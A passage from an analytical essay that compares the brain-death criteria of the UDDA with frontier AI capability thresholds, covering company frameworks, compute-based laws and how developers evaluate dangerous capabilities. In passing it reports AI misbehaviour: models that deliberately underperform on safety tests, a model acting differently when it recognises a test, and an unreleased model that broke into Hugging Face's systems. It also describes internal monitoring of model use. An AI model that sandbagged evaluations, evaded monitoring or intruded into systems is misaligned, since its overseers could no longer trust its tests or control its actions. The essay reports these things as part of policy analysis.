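The difference matters because of the hypothalamus, which came up in the Hailu case. It makes vasopressin, a hormone that reaches the blood through the pituitary gland and causes the kidneys to retain water. Without vasopressin, a patient passes large amounts of dilute urine and the salt in the blood becomes too concentrated. Doctors call this diabetes insipidus, though it is unrelated to blood sugar.

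Neurologists noticed years ago that some brain-dead patients never develop diabetes insipidus, which suggests that they are still releasing the hormone that prevents it. This is probably because the pituitary and the nearby connections from the hypothalamus often have a separate blood supply. In a typical case, the injured brain swells inside the rigid skull until the pressure stops blood from entering, but the separate supply escapes most of this pressure.

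Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Bernat cites recent studies in which up to half of the patients who met the American Academy of Neurology's criteria still released enough hormone to prevent diabetes insipidus. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report estimates from 9 to 90 per cent.

When a patient's hypothalamus still controls the body's water, that is more than the mere cellular activity the statute allows. The President's Commission had said that activity in cells did not matter unless it had some significance for the organism as a whole, and this control clearly does. Bernat prefers to limit "functions" to things a doctor can observe in a neurological examination, such as breathing and reflexes, but he still accepts that these patients do not meet the requirement that "all functions" have ceased. According to Fitzsimmons and colleagues, some doctors have denied that the hypothalamus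 is part of the brain, which is anatomically wrong.

In 2019 the Academy said that doctors could declare death even if this hormone release continued. According to Fitzsimmons and colleagues, the Academy acknowledged at the time that this conflicted with the legal definition, but its 2023 guideline repeated the position without the acknowledgement. The guideline also replaced "irreversible" loss of function with "permanent" loss.

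The Academy's experts may well be right that secreting a little hormone does not make someone alive. But that is a judgement about the criterion for death, which the President's Commission thought society should make through legislation. When doctors make it in a guideline, the result is definitional drift, a gradual change in what a threshold covers without any single open decision to change it. Drift does not explain the whole gap, because the Harvard criteria of 1968 did not include a hormone test either. Doctors were therefore probably testing for less than "all functions" from the day the drafters chose those words.

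### Changing the law or changing the tests

Several groups want to change the law to match practice. Lewis and colleagues proposed an explicit exception for hormone release. Omelianchuk, Bernat and others proposed a "neurorespiratory" criterion, under which a patient is dead after a brain injury that permanently removes the capacity for consciousness, the ability to breathe and the brainstem reflexes. The best argument for this criterion is that it uses losses that matter to patients and families and that doctors can check. A person who has lost all three will not wake up, even if the hypothalamus still functions.

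Fitzsimmons and colleagues would instead change the tests. They want hospitals to add an assessment of the hypothalamus, and they cite the American College of Physicians, which also favours keeping the legal definition and improving the examination. They argue that a medical society cannot amend a statute, and that a doctor should not tell a family that the whole brain has stopped while knowing that part of it may still be working. They also fear that if the line is moved to include patients who are almost dead, it could be moved again.

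If half of the patients whom doctors now declare brain dead still release some hormones, that half would count as alive under the proposal. Their families could still agree to stop the ventilator, but surgeons could not take their organs while their hearts were beating without breaking the dead donor rule, which allows surgeons to take vital organs only from people who are already dead.

Bernat discusses a different extra test, a scan to show that no blood enters the brain. He notes that researchers have little data on how accurately such scans show that blood flow has stopped completely, and that organ donation groups would probably oppose requiring one because it would reduce the number of donors. A scan might also miss the region in dispute, because its blood arrives by another route.

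### Changing what counts as death

Britain's brainstem standard would close the gap in another way, because most of the bedside tests already examine the brainstem. The British neurologist Christopher Pallis pointed out that the brainstem carries almost all signals between the brain and the body, in addition to its role in consciousness and breathing. He justified the standard by appealing to the Judeo-Christian idea of the soul as breath and consciousness. The President's Council on Bioethics doubted that one culture's beliefs could support a standard for all human deaths, and offered its idea of vital work instead.

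People who favour a consciousness standard think breathing is irrelevant. Some of them argue that a person's identity over time depends on mental processes, so when those end for good the person no longer exists, even if the body is alive. This gives a clear explanation of why TK's growth did not show that he had survived. But it would also count patients in a permanent vegetative state as dead while they breathe unaided, and doctors cannot reliably tell who is aware. The Council quotes an estimate that about a third of chronic vegetative state diagnoses are wrong. Shewmon's cases of two children also give reason to doubt confident claims about which parts of the brain awareness requires.

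Shewmon would return to a standard based on circulation. He keeps the idea that death is the loss of the body's unity, but thinks it happens when damage throughout the body passes a point of no return. The sign is that oxygenated blood, whether moved by a heart or a pump, has stopped circulating for long enough, probably 20 to 30 minutes at ordinary body temperature. The strongest argument for this standard is that hardly anyone disputes that such a patient is dead, so it also satisfies Jonas's demand to lean towards life in cases of doubt. The disadvantage is to people waiting for organs, which deteriorate without oxygen. Shewmon hoped that donation after the heart stops could make up the shortfall, but a wait of 20 or 30 minutes would make that harder.

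Other writers would stop looking for a biological fact that settles the matter. Winston Chiong, a neurologist and philosopher, has argued that no definition of death fits every case and that brain death is best understood as a way of sharpening a vague concept. The President's Commission came close to this view when it wrote that the dead lack a "cluster of attributes" and that no single loss marks death. If the concept is vague, society has to choose where to draw the line, and it can choose for good reasons. Truog defends brain death in this way. The drawback is that people who reject the choice can no longer be told they are wrong about biology. The Council rejected this approach because it held that death is a biological reality, not a matter of social agreement.

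The positions lead to different answers for three kinds of patient.

| Standard | Passes the tests but releases vasopressin | No brain left, body supported for years | Permanent vegetative state, breathing unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDDA, read literally | Alive | Dead | Alive |
| Neurorespiratory or brainstem | Dead | Dead | Alive |
| Consciousness | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Circulation | Alive | Alive | Alive |

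The neurorespiratory criterion looks like the best legal line of the four. Doctors can test for it, it does not depend on the claim that the body will soon collapse, and it classifies patients who breathe unaided as alive. But its supporters would have to say openly that consciousness and breathing are what count, and many people who accepted the UDDA did so for other reasons.

### The revision that stalled

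The Uniform Law Commission, which helped create the UDDA, took up these problems in 2021. A study committee spent a year on the criticisms and recommended a rewrite, and a drafting committee met throughout 2022. Bernat, an outside observer, saw doctors give the commissioners conflicting advice. The drafters soon ruled out removing brain death from the law. Both committees agreed that when a statute and the best accepted medical practice diverge, the statute should generally change.

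They could not agree on how to change it. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), a draft for discussion at a meeting in Honolulu that July, offered two options. One kept the wording of 1980 almost unchanged. Under the other, an individual would be dead after permanent cessation of circulation and breathing, or after permanent

- coma,
- cessation of spontaneous breathing, and
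- loss of brainstem reflexes.

This list would have removed the hypothalamus problem, because a patient whose hypothalamus still released hormones could meet it. It also resembles a set of test results more than a general criterion, so the law and the tests could not easily diverge again, but a reader of the statute would not learn why these three losses amount to death.

Replacing "irreversible" with "permanent" changes what the definition requires. Bernat explains that a loss is irreversible if nobody could undo it with available technology, and permanent if the function will not return by itself and nobody will try to restore it. Doctors already rely on permanence in ordinary practice. When a dying patient has asked not to be resuscitated, they declare death without first proving that resuscitation would fail.

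The choice between "irreversible" and "permanent" has larger consequences for organ donation after the heart stops. Doctors usually declare death about five minutes after circulation ends. By then the loss of circulation is permanent because nobody will intervene, but doctors might still be able to restart the heart. If "irreversible" means impossible to reverse, the donor may be legally alive when surgery begins. Alexander Capron, who had directed the staff of the President's Commission, told Bernat that its members had used the two words interchangeably and had meant "permanent". That is useful evidence of what they intended, but "permanent" has the odd result that two patients in the same physical condition could differ in whether they are dead because a medical team plans to revive only one of them.

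The draft also had optional clauses that would let families gather, receive notice of the testing or object to it. Each state could therefore have chosen between two definitions and decided which optional clauses to add, even though the law was meant to be uniform.

Doctors, ethicists and legal scholars sent in critical comments, according to Fitzsimmons and colleagues, who say the proposal would have written the Academy's guideline into the model law. That is a fair description of the new wording, but the June draft still offered the old wording beside it. Some critics wanted to keep the whole-brain standard and improve the tests, while others thought that brain death was not death. A few commissioners worried that reopening a successful statute in so many divided state legislatures might cause more conflict than leaving it alone.

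The Uniform Law Commission paused the project in 2023 because it could not reach a consensus. *The Enigma of Brain Death* attributes the deadlock to the failure of the integration argument, since the commissioners had learned that a body could live for years after the diagnosis and could not agree on what that implied. This is plausible, but disagreement about the hypothalamus and the word "irreversible" would have been hard to settle anyway. In May 2025 Fitzsimmons and colleagues still described the pause as indefinite.

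The Academy published its new guideline soon after the pause. It adopted "permanent" and allowed doctors to declare death despite hormone release, two changes the commissioners had failed to agree on.

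## How AI capability thresholds are defined and what they trigger

Legislators write the legal definition of death and doctors write the tests, so the tests could stop matching the definition. In a frontier safety framework, a single company defines the danger, chooses the tests and decides what it will do if a model reaches the threshold. The European Union and California already regulate the largest developers, and New York will from January 2027, but their laws leave most of a framework's content to the companies.

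### The parts of a threshold

A complete capability threshold has six parts:

1. a threat model, which is a story of how an AI model could contribute to severe harm;
2. the ability the model would need in that story;
3. a worded level, which sets out how much of the ability is enough to matter;
4. tests for that level;
5. a person or group who decides whether the model has reached it;
6. a consequence, such as stronger safeguards or a halt to development.

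The UDDA defines the threshold for brain death in words and leaves the tests to doctors. It doesn't need to specify consequences because homicide law, inheritance law and transplant rules already attach them to death. When companies wrote the first AI frameworks, no law attached consequences to how well a model could hack, so the companies had to specify those too.

It makes sense to identify the harm first and then decide how to test for it. A company that starts from its existing tests may end up with a threshold for whatever those tests measure.

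### OpenAI's cybersecurity levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, but in September it was still applying the April 2025 wording.

OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be plausible, measurable and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to repair. Because the danger must be measurable, one that nobody can test for gets no threshold, however severe it might be. OpenAI studies several such dangers separately, including models that deliberately do badly on safety tests. Studying them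 is probably better than setting thresholds that nobody can apply, but it means the thresholds don't necessarily cover the worst dangers.

The two cybersecurity levels come from two threat models. For High, attackers already know how to break into computer systems, but a shortage of skilled labour limits how many attacks they can carry out. An AI model that does the skilled work removes this limit, so defenders face many more attacks of a familiar kind. For Critical, the AI model finds previously unknown ways into well-protected systems. One person could then attack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

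OpenAI turns these into two worded levels:

- A model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do this by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations.
- A model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

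Either condition is enough for Critical. A model that is excellent at finding flaws but poor at planning an attack would still qualify.

This wording contains no numbers. Doctors know that carbon dioxide must reach 60 mm Hg in the apnea test, but OpenAI's staff have to decide how many systems are "many" and how well protected a "reasonably hardened" target is. In lawyers' terms, the wording is much closer to a standard than to a rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also objects that High requires the model to automate attacks, although a model could make human hackers far more dangerous before it could work alone. The wording can be read more generously, because OpenAI lists automation as one way of removing a bottleneck and does not rule out others. OpenAI's staff could also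 disagree about which reading is right, with a launch date approaching.

OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand which score suggests that a model may have reached a capability level. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. They treat the result as a minimum, since someone may later find a better way to use the model. If the scores are high or hard to interpret, OpenAI can ask for a "deep dive", such as trials by human experts or outside laboratories.

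However, many of these are rule-out tests. A model that fails one probably lacks the ability, but a model that passes may or may not have it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with AI laws, acknowledges this limit and describes the finding that a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, makes that judgement and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The Harvard committee wanted to keep anyone involved in a later transplant out of the decision about death, but OpenAI's framework has no similar rule to keep the people responsible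 for a product from deciding how dangerous it is.

### What High and Critical trigger

If a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect it against theft and have safeguards against misuse before release. The company also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before its staff use the model on a large scale. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, even if it never plans to release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified any such safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model.

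OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September while the rewrite was still unfinished, announced that the company's GPT-6 Astra model met the Critical level. After another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the new controls included encrypting saved copies of the model and monitoring its use inside the company, with staff on call to stop it. The model also had to pass safety tests before staff could use it.

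These are substantial measures, and the delay was presumably expensive. But OpenAI declared the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement, so by then the instruction to halt had no effect. The framework also requires extra safeguards once the company expects a model to reach Critical, and OpenAI had started on those weeks earlier. The result was a partial slowdown based on a forecast, rather than the full stop that the word "halt" suggests. This may be more useful than a full stop that begins only after the company finds that a model is Critical.

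### How OpenAI and Anthropic word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, covers some of the same dangers as OpenAI's framework, with different wording.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help to create one | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to create or obtain one and deploy it |
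| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop one | Replaces the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need |
| Automated AI research | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | No separate level |
| Faster AI progress | Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Can replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or doubles the rate of progress |

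The table leaves out cyberattack because Anthropic had no threshold for it. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had four thresholds: the two for weapons, one for automated research and one for sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily. The changes Anthropic logged through May did not add one for cyberattack. A model that could break into many hardened systems on its own would trigger OpenAI's strongest duty, but that ability alone would not cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds. Anthropic could still restrict such a model without a threshold being crossed, and it has written that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit.

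For known weapons, OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds assume a person with nearly the same background. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. The thresholds differ on what that person must be able to do with the model's help. A model that can guide a biology graduate through making a known toxin, but can't help spread it, seems to meet OpenAI's High level, which requires only that the novice can create the threat. It does not meet Anthropic's threshold, which also requires deployment and serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's threshold is closer to the harm that people fear, but OpenAI's is easier to test, since a laboratory can check whether a volunteer has made a harmless stand-in but can hardly rehearse an attack.

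The difference is larger for a model that controls laboratory equipment. A model meets the other criterion for OpenAI's Critical level if it can complete the whole process of making a dangerous agent without a human, even if the agent is already known and regulated. OpenAI would then have to halt development. Anthropic's higher threshold covers only new weapons, so the same model would fall under its threshold for known weapons, and Anthropic would have to maintain the protections it already has in place.

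The companies also disagree about which experts count when the weapon is new. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes that would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place. If the team already has the specialist and the model helps them finish a design they could not have finished alone, it meets OpenAI's condition of enabling an expert but not Anthropic's condition of replacing one.

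Both companies also use a fixed year for comparison. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic asks whether a team would have needed the specialist if it had only the best AI models of 2023. This is sensible because, if they compared each new model with those already on the market, a series of small improvements across the industry could add up to a large one without any single model seeming to add much.

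### Measuring faster research

The thresholds for automated research depend partly on how fast the company is making progress. AI reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it causes an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3, two of the company's earlier models, in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. The pace has to last for several months.

Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power for training each year and get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year brings two years' progress, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Anthropic compares the new rate with the fastest it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation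 caused much of the increase and that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

If AI progress ran at three times its 2024 rate for a year, and 2024 was a fair baseline for both companies, it would probably meet Anthropic's threshold. It would not meet OpenAI's speed condition, which requires progress at five times the baseline rate. OpenAI would then have to rely on its other condition, a superhuman AI researcher, which it includes as an early sign. The speed condition is a late sign, as OpenAI acknowledges, because it can be met only after several months of very fast progress.

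Anthropic's lower threshold has a milder consequence. The company plans to log and analyse all critical activities in its AI development, work on unusually strong security, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish a report that at least one outside expert reviews. It does not promise to stop, whereas OpenAI prescribes a halt at its Critical level until suitable safeguards exist. A company may accept an early threshold more readily if crossing it triggers lighter duties, so the wording of a threshold can't be judged without considering the duties attached to it.

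### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research. The April 2026 version added lower "tracked" levels for some dangers. For each critical level, the company also sets an alert threshold, which a model should reach first. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. If they find that the model is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold.

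An alert threshold gives Google DeepMind time to prepare, which OpenAI lacked when Astra approached Critical. But changing the threshold after a model reaches it can also make the company miss a real warning. In each case, the company has to judge whether the threshold was too sensitive or the model was too close to the dangerous capability.

The framework published in September 2025 set the biological level at the point where a model's help to people with low to medium resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Because this definition depends partly on harm, staff applying it need to estimate how many such people exist and how often they would succeed, as well as what the model can do.

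Google DeepMind's duties also depend on where the model is used. Its rules on misuse require safeguards on the model's behaviour only when the model goes to outside users, not during internal use or further development, though protection against theft applies earlier. If a company built a model with extreme hacking ability and kept it in-house, OpenAI's rules would require safeguards against misbehaviour during development, while Google DeepMind's rules on misuse would mainly require the company to guard the weights. Google DeepMind's separate rules on AI research do cover risky internal use. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

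Meta's February 2025 framework based its levels on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, taking into account how the company planned to release it. A model can therefore fall below the threshold because the company's safeguards are good, whereas OpenAI assesses the model's ability first and the safeguards afterwards. Meta's test is closer to measuring harm, which is what people ultimately care about, but it makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the company found that the model was weak or that its own protections were strong.

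### When the duty depends on other companies

Unlike a declaration of death at most hospitals, the duties that follow from an AI threshold can depend on what other institutions do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may count a model as adding little risk if the public can already get similar models with few protections.

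Anthropic now separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the threat of new biological weapons, it recommends industry-wide security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, but for itself it promises only protections at least as strong as those it already uses, applied to more kinds of request. It argues that if only one developer stopped, the least careful developers would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to leave in place promises it would not keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

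The argument about competitors is serious, because a dangerous model does the same harm whoever releases it. But it means that a threshold can lose some of its force even when neither the model nor its wording has changed. What happens when a model crosses the threshold depends partly on what other companies are doing at the time.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers wanted a threshold they could set without settling these disagreements, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. A compute threshold is based on the total number of arithmetic operations, which serves as a proxy for ability.

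Two numbers are enough for an estimate. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. D is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore

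operations ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's threshold of 10²⁶. A model of the same size would need about 83 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold, more than five times as many.

A compute threshold is the closest thing in AI policy to a blood-alcohol limit. A developer can work out the figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it against data centre records, without either having to decide what "reasonably hardened" means. The threshold also exempts most small companies and university researchers, since few of them can afford that much computing power.

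Computation is a weak proxy for ability because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations today would need about 2 × 10²⁴ in two years, putting an equally capable model well below the EU's line.

The formula also misses some of the newer ways of improving a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, and a count of training tokens can leave out the computation used to produce those attempts. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability with relatively little computation. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training. A trained model may also do much better with better tools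 or more time to work on a problem, neither of which changes the number of operations used to train it.

A compute threshold can also cover models that aren't dangerous, because a company can use a great deal of computation to train a mediocre model. The threshold works better for choosing which developers a law should cover than for identifying dangerous models, and current laws mostly use it for the first purpose.

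### What the laws require

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model lacks those capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Because of these exceptions, the threshold is not quite a bright line. Developers of covered models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

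A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter write a framework covering four dangers: weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They define risk levels by what a model can do, and at least one level must be above any the model has reached. They decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they release the model.

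California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify catastrophic risks, but the law does not set those thresholds. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

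New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that made it similar to California's law. The RAISE Act has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
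| Compute line | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue needed for full duties | none | over $500 million | over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
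| In force | duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | since January 2026 | from January 2027 |

The developer of the model in the example, trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would have duties in Europe but none under either state law, even if the model could do everything in OpenAI's description of a Critical model. A less efficient developer could use six times the computation to reach the same ability and be covered in all three places.

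President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. The order set up a task force to challenge them in court and called for federal legislation to override any that conflicted with a national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so only Congress or the courts could displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In July 2026 Anthropic still had a separate compliance framework for laws such as SB 53.

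### Who fills in the content

Lawmakers have specified which developers the laws cover, mostly with numbers, but have largely left those developers to decide the harder question of which abilities are too dangerous. The UDDA also leaves details open by referring to "accepted medical standards", but the medical profession sets those standards, so a doctor can't use a private method. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish what is, in effect, its own private method. The developer must explain how it has taken account of national and international standards and common industry practice, but it doesn't have to use the same thresholds as anyone else.

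OpenAI's governance framework, which covers its legal duties, counts a risk as severe if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, figures that closely follow SB 53. In OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, the figures are thousands of deaths or serious injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet the governance framework's capability levels for weapons and cyberattack repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical wording almost word for word. Its safeguards might be expected to start at a lower level of capability, since it takes less skill to do a billion dollars' worth of damage than several hundred billion.

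OpenAI seems to have kept its existing levels and added the new definition of harm to them. That may be reasonable for a pathogen that spreads by itself, since the abilities that could cause the smaller harm may be nearly the same as those that could cause the larger one. It is harder to justify for cyberattacks, which vary widely in scale. OpenAI has set no levels for harmful manipulation, one of the four dangers named in the European code. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release would work better than testing beforehand.

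Companies know far more about their models than legislators do, which is a reason to let them set the thresholds. The same argument supported leaving the tests for death to doctors. A detailed list of forbidden abilities written in 2024 would already be badly out of date. But when Hailu's father challenged the hospital in Nevada, the judges could compare the hospital's tests with what other doctors accepted. A Californian court can check whether a developer followed its own framework and described it honestly, but it would have much less to compare the threshold with if someone argued that it was too high.

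European regulators have more power to reject a company's view of what risk is acceptable. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. To overrule a company, though, it would need experts who can challenge the company's own experts on how dangerous the model is.

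## How developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold

A regulator who wants to overrule a company has to begin with the company's own finding about its model. Developers usually reach that finding in four steps:

1. Staff run quick tests, mostly questions with known answers, to see whether they can rule out the dangerous ability.
2. If they can't, specialists run harder tests, such as long exercises under expert supervision or laboratory trials with volunteers.
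3. Staff write a judgement on what all the results mean.
4. Senior people accept or reject that judgement and decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Quick tests

OpenAI's biology tests for its High level, which concerns help for novices, are a good example of the first step. OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, including know-how that nobody writes down, so most of the questions are about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. The company calls the warning score for each test an "indicative threshold". OpenAI published these results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026:

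| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI based the thresholds on human experts' scores. For the know-how test, it used the score experts would get if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer. For the other three tests, it used roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts beat. The expert group for the last test had only 12 scientists, so that threshold depends on how two or three people happened to do.

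The know-how result also depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, which is below the threshold, and refused or sidestepped another 16. OpenAI counts those 16 as correct, which puts Astra above the threshold. It does this because a refusal can hide knowledge that a determined user might still get out of the model. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but Astra may not have known any of those 16 answers.

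Astra scored below the threshold on the published procedures test, even with refusals counted. That would have ruled out the ability if one low score were enough. OpenAI still treated the model as High as a precaution, noting that it was above the other three thresholds, although two of those tests may have become too easy. Each test has an exact threshold, but the company has to decide how to classify a model with mixed results.

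### Why passing proves little

Suppose staff think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model could really help a novice. A model with that ability would almost certainly pass a quick test, say 98 per cent of the time. But 70 per cent of models without it might pass too, because they know the textbook material and still could not get anyone through the practical work. After a pass, the chance that the model has the ability is

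(0.20 × 0.98) / (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.26.

A pass raises the estimated probability that a model has crossed the threshold only from 20 to 26 per cent, because a model below the threshold has a 70 per cent chance of passing. A fail would lower the estimate to less than 2 per cent. As models learn more biology, the 70 per cent rises towards 98, the pass rate for models above the threshold. Once the two rates are equal, staff learn nothing from the test.

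A failing score can also mislead. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, a model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. The right answer was always a single protein, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Astra scored 0 per cent, while the older and generally weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent. Picking one protein at random should work about a fifth of the time, so Astra's zero probably reflects its approach to the question more than a lack of knowledge. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes a low score weaker evidence that it lacks an ability.

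OpenAI's tests for the higher Critical level in biology are even less direct. In one, the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, which is much safer than testing with a human pathogen but, as OpenAI acknowledges, not directly relevant to a threat. Astra missed the threshold on all four current tests, but that rules out the dangerous ability only if any model that could design a weapon could also do these tasks. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds, most of which it still described as difficult to set.

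The bedside examination for brain death has a similar asymmetry. A single cough rules out brain death, while a missing cough might only mean that the patient is sedated. But doctors have an agreed list of criteria, and a patient who meets all of them is dead under the guideline. AI developers have no agreed list for establishing that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 policy that it could not yet give details in advance about which evaluations would decide this.

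### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic had already faced this problem in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out this ability, although it had not concluded that the model had it.

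The most visible of these safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it tightened security against theft of the model's weights.

The policy required the safeguards when a model had a certain ability. The company applied them to Opus 4 because it had not shown that the model lacked the ability, which is a much easier condition to meet. This seems right for a dangerous technology, since a company that had to act only on proof of the ability would have a reason not to look for that proof. When doctors are in doubt, they also choose the option where a mistake does less harm. If they can't complete the examination and no extra test settles the matter, they treat the patient as alive.

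But a precautionary decision doesn't settle whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments that a danger had arrived. It found that its own uncertainty made a weak case to outsiders, since another developer could fairly reply that Anthropic had shown only that it was unsure.

### Laboratory trials and the zone of ambiguity

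The obvious way to answer the biological question is a laboratory uplift trial. Researchers randomly divide inexperienced volunteers into two groups and give both the same harmless task, such as growing cells or assembling a safe stand-in for a pathogen. One group can use the model, and the other has only the internet. The difference in their success is the uplift. The trial tests whether people can do the work with the model's help, which written questions cannot show.

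Trials like this are slow partly because they need many people. If p and q are the success rates in the two groups, the number of volunteers needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference is roughly

7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

Suppose 20 per cent of volunteers succeed with the internet and 40 per cent with the model. Researchers need about 80 people in each group to detect that difference. If the work is harder and the model raises the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, they need about 430 in each group, although the rate still doubles. A smaller trial could easily miss a doubling that matters a great deal. Every participant needs laboratory space, materials and weeks of supervision.

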